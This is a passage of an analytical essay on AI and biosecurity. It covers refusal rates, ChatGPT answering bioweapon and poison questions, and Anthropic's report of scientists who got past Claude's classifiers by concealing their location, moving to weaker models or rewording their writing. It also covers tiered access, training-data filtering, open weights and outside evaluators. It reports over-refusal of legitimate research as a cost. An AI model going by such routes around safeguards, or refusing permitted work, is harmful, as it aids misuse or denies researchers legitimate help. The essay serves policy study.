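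Low rates of wrongful refusal are also hard to prove. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening program for AI agents in biology that refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. With 95% confidence, that rules out only rates above about 1%. A 1% rate would still block a million out of 100 million innocent questions. The plans also followed fixed templates, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would handle real scientists' varied phrasing.

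### The ChatGPT answers

A filter can also err by letting a harmful question through. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, published in July 2026, of ChatGPT's answers to such questions. The investigation found that hundreds of users around the world had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons, beginning in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT gave some of them instructions at the level of a high school student. Biology and terrorism experts reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

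OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them for safety before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It had banned the users but, according to the *Journal*, had not told the authorities. OpenAI said it does refer cases to the police when it finds a credible danger. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) points out that no federal law required OpenAI to report the users.

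Trained refusal failed in these conversations, and monitoring worked only after the users had their answers. It is unclear how much those answers added to what the users could have found elsewhere. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. "Hundreds" also counts only the users someone noticed, and it doesn't show how many other people got such answers or how many of the hundreds meant any harm.

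The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds some of the *Journal*'s reporting on what happened inside OpenAI. The company had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding troubling answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers.

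That instruction may have put business before safety, but a conscientious executive would also worry about wrongly refusing researchers, who greatly outnumber attackers. The same imbalance complicates reporting to the police. If most people who ask about poisons are curious, writing a novel, or testing the chatbot, reporting all of them would overwhelm the police with the names of innocent people. Reporting only the credible threats would require judging intent from a few lines of text, which is the same problem the filter had.

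### Five research projects

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) is the fullest public account of how a company makes these judgements. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. All of them had hidden that they were in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries. It calls them working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

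In one case, a user asked for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, and the classifier blocked every exchange about it, as intended. The content alone was ambiguous, because similar research could lead to better vaccines, but Anthropic was also worried that the work was to take place at a military research institute. The company investigated, banned the accounts involved, and told other AI companies and government authorities. The people running the service that the scientists relied on were back within days. The research continued despite the blocked requests, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results, which described the changes to the virus in milder terms. The classifier did not detect that the editing was for the same project.

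Another scientist spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals, the subject of the two papers that NSABB had tried to redact. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the scientist used its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical assistance with data analysis and ideas for studies. This kind of refusal resembles redaction more than rejection, because the scientist still got help, though of lower quality. It protects less over time, because a company's weakest model next year may be as good as a strong one today.

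In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The proposed research aimed to find out which genes help viruses in the smallpox family evade the immune system. The classifier let the work through because the stated purpose was to weaken a virus. Anthropic observes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to strengthen one.

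The remaining two projects used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins. Their stated aims were largely therapeutic, such as new painkillers, and many medicines do come from poisons. Both went largely unimpeded, which Anthropic says was by design. It had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, whereas these were experts working on new compounds that might become drugs or weapons. One of the scientists also told Claude to describe some of the substances vaguely in progress reports to a national research programme. This might make an investigator curious, but a filter that checks only a single request about a progress report would have little basis for blocking it.

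The classifier fully blocked only one of the five projects, and only at first. Anthropic stopped the others by banning accounts, after Claude had already helped. In the two toxin cases, it gives the user's location as the reason for the ban. The biology alone had not triggered its safeguards, and a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have been able to continue.

Anthropic concludes that in highly technical fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it cannot reliably identify what the user intends. Asking the user would not solve this, because a skilled attacker would give a respectable reason. Openly harmful requests therefore tend to come from amateurs. A user may also answer honestly and be wrong. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed they were doing basic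 or defensive science.

Anthropic is describing the limits of its own product, which makes its account more believable. It also sells the remedy it recommends, access for trusted users, but the cases support its point about classifiers whether or not that remedy is sound. A stricter classifier would have stopped the toxin projects along with much legitimate drug research, while a looser one would have helped with the first grant application.

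### Were the scientists doing anything wrong?

Outside experts disagreed about what the five cases show. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes two who had reviewed the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the cases as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens.

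Both went further than Anthropic. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". The company said it had erred on the side of caution because the consequences of missing a real weapons project could be so serious.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He pointed out in Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, that all the pathogens in the report already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armies also have ordinary reasons to study infections, and the American military pays for such research to protect its troops. Someone who hides their location might be working for a secret programme, but might equally be an ambitious scientist trying to get the best tools. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases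 were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help that their American and European colleagues get.

Anthropic's other figures fit that reading fairly well. It examined 30 days of activity it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many of the 35 had notable dual-use potential. It chose the five published cases from a much larger body of work because they were the most worrying, so they cannot show how common dangerous projects are.

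The sceptics have the stronger argument about intent. Nothing in the published account establishes that any of the five was a weapons project, and Weber treats an open question as settled. That does not mean that Anthropic should have helped, because the scientists could have meant well and still produced a result that somebody else could misuse, as the mousepox researchers did. NSABB judged Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers by what readers could do with them, and never accused either scientist of bad intentions. By that test, a refusal may be right even when the person asking is honest, though that person will reasonably feel insulted.

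Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the attempts and publishing them, but was troubled that both were voluntary. Gounder notes that no American law required the company to build the classifier or issue the report. When Claude refused the scientists in the first case, they could turn to another company's model with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic did not say whether that model answered.

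Koblentz told Gounder what would help to show whether a project belonged to a weapons programme: the scientist's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the source of the money, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. A journal editor or a funding agency has much of this information. Anthropic likewise concluded that "account and institutional signals" are necessary to establish that a user is legitimate (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Anthropic and its critic Koblentz disagree about the five scientists, but both want information that a question typed into a chat window does not contain.

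## Restricted access: controlling who gets the answer and what a model learns

Restricted access means checking information such as a scientist's employer, publications and funding, then giving hazardous details only to people with a reason to need them. This information reveals more about a project than a question typed into a chat window. The approach falls between publishing a result in full and withholding it entirely. Several NSABB members wanted it for the bird flu papers, but nobody had set up a system for sharing the details this way.

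Restricted access takes a lot of administration. Someone has to verify applicants' identities, and some body has to decide which of them qualify, preferably one with nothing to gain from the decision. Applicants need a way to appeal, because a clerical error could delay a virologist's work by a year. Funding has to last as long as the information stays dangerous, which may be decades, but research grants usually run for a few years.

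### The screening data of 2025

One life sciences team has set up a channel of this kind. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order is dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four of these companies to test the software against designs made with AI. They found a weakness and developed fixes.

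Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by the company's chief scientific officer, describes how the team adopted a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw keep it confidential until there is a fix. The team worked in confidence with its partners for ten months and published in *Science* in October 2025, after the repairs were in wide use.

The study's data and code might still help an attacker. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. The team published the paper in *Science* and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

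The scheme sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software. Researchers who want access give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Approved applicants must sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive the data. Microsoft describes these agreements as tailored, so the terms are presumably stricter for the higher tiers, but its account does not give each tier's requirements.

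The scheme also provides for declassifying material once the risk subsides, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. An endowment funds the work permanently, following the example of a Stanford study of AI that has funding for as long as the university exists.

Restricting access was easier in this case than with bird flu. The published paper could warn screening companies and governments without the withheld files, and mostly specialists need those files. No health agency was waiting for the data to track an outbreak, and no other country had a claim to it.

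The scheme is hard to evaluate. Microsoft's account mentions no appeal procedure, and nobody appears to have published how many people have applied, how many the committee has turned down or how long it takes to decide. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard, so there is probably no older scheme of the same kind to compare it with.

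### Credentials for questions

Wybitul (2025) proposed a similar approach for chatbots in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Some questions, such as how antibodies recognise a virus, could come from a vaccine designer or an attacker. Under Wybitul's proposal, the chatbot would refuse to answer these unless a third party had checked the user's credentials.

The developer works with experts to divide a hazardous subject into categories of knowledge, and rates each category by how often it serves harmful and harmless purposes. The developer then sets an access requirement for each one. Basic biology might need none, common laboratory methods might need proof of identity, and the most sensitive topics might need a government certificate for handling dangerous microbes. Existing services can check a user's identity for less than $2.

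When the model produces an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, the system can withhold the answer and show the user which credential is needed. When the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before releasing it. Classifier mistakes burden honest users less with this system, because a virologist who keeps setting off the filter can get access by verifying once.

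Wybitul argues that for questions a chatbot already refuses, adding a credential route is a pure gain for honest users, who can either accept the refusal, as they do now, or go through verification and get the answer. Wybitul adds that safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. The safety claim depends heavily on that condition, because a credential route lets in the few attackers who have good credentials, whom a flat refusal would stop.

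Requiring verification for questions that chatbots now answer freely would make it harder to assemble a dangerous answer from many harmless-looking ones, but every honest user asking that category of question would have to verify too. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded credentials for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and compares this with the roughly 0.5% that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused. That comparison is out of date, since the newer two-stage system refuses about 0.05%. The crude system would now affect 17 times as many queries as the filter does, although checking someone's identity once is a smaller burden than refusing them every time.

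The proposal also assumes that experts can separate the dangerous parts of a subject from the rest. As evidence that they sometimes can, Wybitul cites the treaty banning chemical weapons, which lists ingredients as well as finished weapons. This may be harder in biology, and Wybitul accepts that some harmful projects might need only knowledge that harmless work also needs.

### The programmes of 2026

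Developers have since begun to run similar schemes, though they mostly vet organisations rather than check each question against a list of credentials. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to selected customers. The first included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

GPT-Rosalind now has two levels of access, Discovery and Research, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of a separate programme that lets vetted organisations use the company's ordinary models for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the conditions under which approved life scientists can use Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of the company's strongest public model that lacks the standard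 biology safeguards.

| Programme | Who can qualify | What it unlocks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | organisations with a biology purpose that fits their mission | ordinary models, for the uses in the approved application | the customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | approved organisations | an older Rosalind model for everyday work, such as data analysis and planning experiments | stricter than for Research |
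| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | organisations that pass a further review | the strongest Rosalind models, for frontier biology | less strict than for Discovery |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | vetted life scientists | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic keeps exchanges for 30 days by default |

To get access to GPT-Rosalind, an organisation has to show that its research has a clear public benefit, that it controls who uses the model, and that it has procedures for reporting misconduct. OpenAI's *Request access* also asks for a named person accountable for safety, and the applicant must pass a government ID check. Approval for an organisation does not automatically cover everyone who works there, and one laboratory's approval does not extend to another just because they share a university email domain.

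Much of the supervision therefore falls to the customer. For the programme covering its ordinary models, OpenAI requires the customer to have someone responsible for watching for insider threats, and to review periodically who has access. This makes sense, since a laboratory head knows far more than OpenAI does about what a colleague is working on, but it makes the safeguard depend on how well the laboratory is managed.

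OpenAI monitors Discovery users more closely than Research users, even though Research users have the more capable models. The company presumably treats vetting and monitoring as substitutes, so it monitors less where it has vetted more. That works if vetting is good at finding people with harmful aims, which is doubtful.

Approved users run OpenAI's strongest biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, through Codex, the company's agent, or through a product called Work, and some can build it into their own software. The model is not available in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI therefore gives the scientists it trusts most with hazardous answers a system that can also act. For these users, it relies on knowing its customers and gives up whatever protection came from limiting the system to answering questions.

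Anthropic's test results give a rough idea of what users gain from vetting. Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards, which evidently hinder most scientific work very little. The difference is much larger in the restricted areas. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported in August that Fable 5, an earlier version, passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, and was not yet usable for professional drug development.

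Appeals are the weakest part of these programmes. OpenAI can suspend a customer of its biology programme "in its sole discretion", without a refund. Rosalind applicants with questions about a decision are told to follow the instructions in the notice or contact customer support. As far as the published terms show, no outside body hears complaints. Harris complained that everyone who reviewed dual-use papers had a reason to say yes. A company selling access has one too, because it earns money from the customers it approves, though it also has to fear the scandal that would follow a bad approval.

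### Who is left out

The requirements suit large companies. Amgen already has people who run background checks and keep track of passwords, but a five-person laboratory may not. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but it limits the way around that friction to select institutions with service agreements.

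Smaller groups have some ways to get access. Academic laboratories can apply for GPT-Rosalind without a large corporate contract, but only at universities in the United States. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use for defensive projects, such as monitoring outbreaks and developing treatments. Money is a separate obstacle. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*, but credits do not help a biologist whose questions the filter blocks.

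Wybitul warns that a system that accepts only certificates issued by some countries shuts out researchers everywhere else, and recommends that developers work with regional authorities and review unusual cases by hand in the meantime. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes fair access one of its two main principles, along with stricter rules for riskier tools.

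CEPI, an international partnership that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, faces the same question over an AI system it is building for pandemic preparedness. It wants responsible users anywhere in the world to get the data and tools they need, which it considers a key challenge. Its answer includes setting clear, objective criteria in advance. It raised the question at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, held with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa.

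Criteria set in advance would have spared NSABB some of its trouble in 2012, when other countries suspected that an American committee would decide access by whom it trusted. But even objective criteria can favour rich countries, as a requirement for a full-time security officer would. A better rule might let a small laboratory meet such a requirement through another institution, such as a regional institute that managed the user accounts and took responsibility for the people using them.

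A laboratory abroad can also meet a company's requirements for access and still lose it. In mid-2026, American export controls made Anthropic's Mythos 5 unavailable. When the company restored it, a set of government-approved US organisations got it back first. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations and trusted partners. A public health institute that had built its outbreak monitoring on such a model would have good reason to look for one it could run itself.

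Fair access also matters for safety, because new infections often appear first in places with few well-equipped laboratories. The laboratories there were the ones that needed the bird flu data. A scheme that gave the best models only to rich countries might leave the people who see an outbreak first with weaker tools for understanding it.

### What a credential cannot show

A credential check can confirm that someone is a virologist without revealing their intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The scientist would have passed almost any test of professional standing. He died before a trial, so no court tested the evidence. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct danger because they get past verification and monitoring that would stop an outsider.

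Vetting can stop most attackers but remove much less of the danger, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 people who intend harm want restricted answers from a chatbot, 45 of them amateurs and five of them trained scientists. Vetting turns away all the amateurs and admits all the scientists, so it stops 90% of the attackers. Suppose also that the answers add 20 times as much to a scientist's chance of success as to an amateur's. If the danger added by helping one amateur counts as one unit, the total without vetting is 45 + 5 × 20 = 145 units. Vetting removes 45 of them, or 31%.

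Vetting users removes much more of the risk if amateurs gain more from a model's answers than experts do. The uplift trials do not show whether this is so, because nearly all of them studied novices.

Whether vetting makes the world safer also depends on the policy it replaces. Vetting keeps out the 45 amateurs if the alternative is giving everyone the answers. If the alternative is refusing everyone, it helps thousands of honest scientists but also lets in five trained attackers. The help to scientists may well justify that risk, but developers tend to describe restricted access as a safeguard even though it is less strict than refusing everyone.

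Verification can also deter misuse and help investigators. Users whose real names are on file have more to lose, and investigators have somewhere to start if something goes wrong. The scientists Anthropic banned in 2026 had hidden their location, which a proper identity check would have made harder. But the check would not have shown what their research was for, which was Anthropic's question about them.

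Wybitul warns that records tying real names to questions create a risk of surveillance and leaks. A log of every vetted virologist's questions would be useful to an employer's rival and to an attacker looking for ideas. Anthropic plans to let business customers keep the exchanges on their own computers, where automatic monitoring would still run. That would reduce the amount of sensitive material in one place, but each customer would have to guard its share.

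### Leaving hazardous material out of training

All these schemes leave the hazardous knowledge inside the model and control who can get it out. A developer could instead remove hazardous documents from the pre-training text to try to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge. If this worked, neither an insider nor an impostor could get the knowledge from the model.

This differs from unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. Wybitul cites work suggesting that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, so it can come back.

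In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of such threats, as measured by harmless stand-in questions, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted learning from as many as 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of this text, and did so more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards were added after training.

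Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, from the same month, reports a more modest result. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, where guessing would score about 25%, filtering lowered a model's score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed about a third of its advantage over guessing. The company found that the model kept its useful abilities. The remaining two thirds is of little concern in a model that knew so little to begin with, but it would matter more in a leading model, which starts with far more knowledge.

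"No loss of unrelated abilities" is also less reassuring to biologists than to other users. It means that the model can still write code and discuss history. The losses will fall on subjects close to the filtered material, such as vaccine design, and tests of unrelated abilities cannot detect them.

Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the question, so a chatbot that searches the web before answering can recover some of what the filter removed. A more capable model might also work out a missing fact from the ordinary biology it learned, and experiments on small models cannot show how often that would happen.

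The record with biological models is less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, tried to exclude viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained the model further on similar data and gave it a modest ability in the area the developers had tried to exclude. They conclude that filtering alone is not enough. Filtering had removed the knowledge from the model, but the missing data was still publicly available.

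The developer also can't make an exception for vetted users, because the knowledge is missing for everyone. It is like redacting a paper without giving the people who need the details a way to get them. The developer could instead train one full model for vetted scientists and one filtered model for the public. Wybitul expects separate models to hold up well against attack, since the public one would lack the knowledge, but thinks that training and maintaining dozens of them would be impractical. Wybitul suggests concentrating each sensitive subject in a separate part of a single model and switching that part on only for users with the right credential. Anyone who disabled the part to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge. Wybitul calls this method entirely theoretical.

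### Grading biological data

If a filter fails because the excluded data is still public, another option is to restrict access to the data itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science* by Bloomfield and colleagues, proposes that governments and research funders do this for a narrow set of pathogen data that is especially likely to help someone misuse AI. The proposal follows a call for tighter controls by an international group of more than 100 scientists. It would assign data to "biosecurity data levels", similar to the safety levels laboratories use for microbes.

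Bloomfield and colleagues want nearly everything else to stay open. They write that unrestricted access to data "has generally served science and society well", and they ask governments to reassess the restrictions regularly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the University of Virginia, treats this plan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework as complementary, because the plan grades data and the framework grades the tools people build from it.

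The Fink report is a useful precedent for the plan because it recommended that scientists look for hazards before beginning an experiment. A decision about who may use a dataset, made before anyone trains a model on it, is a similarly early check. The American policy of July 2026 lacks that check because it does not cover most purely computational research.

Access controls work only on data that has not yet spread. Laboratories around the world already have copies of the genomes in public databases, which no one can now recall. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, therefore focuses on the large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years to train more powerful models. The funders of those datasets can set the terms of access before release.

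Yassif thinks it is unresolved how much data a scheme would have to cover. Restricting only data about human pathogens would inconvenience few people, but a model might learn much of the same information from data about other organisms. Covering more data would close that gap but subject many more scientists to the rules. Either way, Yassif wants levels of security that match the risk, because an all-or-nothing rule would not work.

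The commentary *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises both proposals but raises the question in its title. In January 2020, scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online for anyone to use, and vaccine designers had what they needed within days. If access had required an application, some of the people who used the genome would have had to wait.

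A restricted-access scheme could allow for emergencies by releasing data automatically when one occurs, or by granting access in advance to laboratories likely to respond. Both need somebody to recognise the emergency in its first days, when a new virus may appear only as a small cluster of pneumonia cases. The better protection is to keep the restricted set as narrow as Bloomfield and colleagues intend, and to exclude plain genomes of viruses already infecting people, because these give attackers little that the outbreak has not already made available.

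### Open weights

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model can take the files down, but copies on other people's computers will keep working, much as a retracted paper stays with everyone who downloaded it.

In most other ways, the model is harder to manage than the paper, because anyone who has a copy can train it on new data and stop it from refusing requests. They can also connect it to tools, so a developer who releases a model as a question-answering system cannot ensure that it remains one.

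Much of the AI used in biology is already open. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 biological tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. It found no correlation between a tool's openness and its potential usefulness for misuse, which suggests that developers have not been holding back the riskier ones.

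General-purpose open models are close behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither figure covers biology, where the gap could be wider or narrower, or includes models that companies offer only to vetted customers.

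If the gap in biology is similar, vetting the users of a closed model delays wider access by months. After that, anyone refused by OpenAI or Anthropic could download a comparable model, unless its developer had filtered the training data. A delay is still worth having if someone uses it to improve defences. But Wittmann's team needed ten months of confidential work to repair DNA screening, which is longer than either estimate of the gap.

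The case for openness is still serious. A laboratory that runs its own copy of a model does not have to send unpublished results or patients' data to a company. Neither a company nor a foreign government can cut off its access, which answers many of the complaints about trusted-user programmes. Open models also let outside researchers look for faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to disclose. *Deep Ignorance* depended on researchers being free to examine models' internals and attack them.

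Those benefits come from openness in general, and very few of them require a model to have learned how to make a dangerous microbe worse. A hospital in Kampala can analyse its patients' infections with an open model that never learned such things. That makes filtering the training data attractive for open-weight models, even though it is incomplete. Whoever runs the model controls its refusals, classifiers and identity checks, but a gap in what it learned remains in every copy until someone finds the missing data and pays for the training to fill it.

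Like a journal editor, the developer of an open model decides once whether to publish and cannot reverse the decision. The developer must find out before release whether the model can give hazardous answers, and must choose the training data before there is a model to test.

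## Independent review: who may declare a system's answers safe

Before a model is released, somebody has to judge whether its answers are dangerous enough to require filtering them, limiting access to vetted users or leaving hazardous material out of the training data. So far the developer, which earns money from the release, has nearly always made that judgment. At a university workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI-testing group Humane Intelligence, described the usual practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

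### Four tests of independence

Suppose a restaurant hired its own hygiene inspector, showed the inspector only the dining room, stayed open whatever the inspector found, and edited the report before anyone read it. Any one of these would give diners a reason to doubt the result. They suggest four tests for anyone who reviews hazardous research or an AI system:

- Appointment: who chooses and pays the reviewer?
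- Access: what may the reviewer see?
- Power: who can stop a release?
- Publication: who can make the verdict public, and who can cut it?

Biology's reviewers have had better access to research than power over it. NSABB's members read both bird flu manuscripts in full, but the board could only advise, and the agency that had paid for the experiments also ran the board. The July 2026 policy should improve how reviewers are appointed and how their work is made public, because it requires the review body to be free of conflicts of interest and to report publicly. But investigators still judge their own projects first, and the new body also only makes recommendations.

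### How developers decide

An AI developer usually sets a threshold in advance, tests the model against it, and adds safeguards if the model crosses it. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds for biology. A model crosses them if it could give serious help to someone with a basic technical background who is trying to make a known kind of weapon.

In 2025, both companies acted without establishing that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic later explained that it added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because better test results meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" such help. In July, OpenAI took the same step for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a web browser and other tools. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

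Shanghai AI Lab applied the same reasoning as the American companies. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests of 18 models from seven developers. The laboratory sorts models into a green zone for routine release, a yellow zone for controlled release with stronger safeguards, and a red zone where development or release should stop. For biological and chemical risks, it was "unable to rule out" that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

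This rule moves the burden of proof, so the same evidence can lead to the opposite decision. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the combined estimate for all five tasks was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A developer that adds safeguards only when tests show a doubling of success would not have added them to those models, but one that adds them unless tests rule out a doubling would have. A bigger trial might have settled whether the models doubled success, but the companies would probably have replaced them by then.

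Acting on a doubt makes sense when the possible harm is large. Suppose safeguards cost honest users $10 million a year in lost work, and would prevent half of the damage from a dangerous model, which would average $10 billion a year. If *q* is the chance that the model really is dangerous, the safeguards are worth having when

*q* × 50% × $10 billion > $10 million,

which means whenever *q* is above 0.2%. The figures are invented, but they show why a developer shouldn't wait for proof.

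They also show that some doubts are too small to justify restrictions, but the phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't specify how small. No test can bring *q* down to zero, so a developer that took the phrase literally would restrict every capable model forever. Biologists would bear much of the burden, through the kind of refusals of routine work that Wintermute and colleagues measured. A developer that has already added safeguards also has less reason to pay for a trial that might show they were unnecessary.

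### Risk reports in 2026

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February, the first under a new version of its safety policy, and plans another every three to six months. The report separates two risks from biological and chemical weapons. The first is that individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain known weapons, a risk Anthropic rated "very low but not negligible". The second is that better-resourced teams, perhaps with expert help, use a model to create new weapons that do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rated this risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

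For each danger, the company estimates the risk its own systems add beyond that from other developers' systems, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate is worth making because it shows the combined risk from equally capable chatbots, even when each one alone adds almost nothing.

The overall verdict is harder to accept from the company alone. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", partly because continuing keeps it in a position to do beneficial things. That may be true, but few companies would conclude that they should stop their work. Reviewers of dual-use papers also tended to take the benefits for granted.

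The decisions also apply model by model. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had the full set of biology safeguards, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 had lighter ones because it had noticeably less knowledge of biology and chemistry. The scientist who planned bird flu research with Anthropic's weakest models took advantage of such a difference.

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company makes these decisions internally and can reverse them. No outside body had to agree when OpenAI lowered GPT-5's biological risk rating in autumn 2025, a change the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

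### Outside assessors

Companies have used outside testers for years, mostly on terms the companies set. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which outsiders can supplement "where appropriate". OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), in a survey, that government institutes and independent laboratories had tested early and near-final versions of its model o3. OpenAI reported the testers' findings in its own documents, "where possible and relevant". OpenAI says the outside tests of GPT-5 covered how well the model could plan laboratory work.

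Government institutes are in some ways the best placed to judge biological answers, because they can combine test results with secret intelligence about who might want a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more than it does about attackers' plans, but it describes its testing with the American and British institutes as voluntary. Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which includes nine countries and the European Union. The network published its first guidance for outside evaluators in July. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, hopes that shared methods will make different evaluators' results easier to compare, but such methods do not give anyone the right to test an unreleased model.

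In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Both companies had signed or cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement in October, with six staff from the nonprofit METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these from the assessors' side. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms for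 all four of OpenAI's agreements.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks from the company's models and practices | similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | versions of the model and records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
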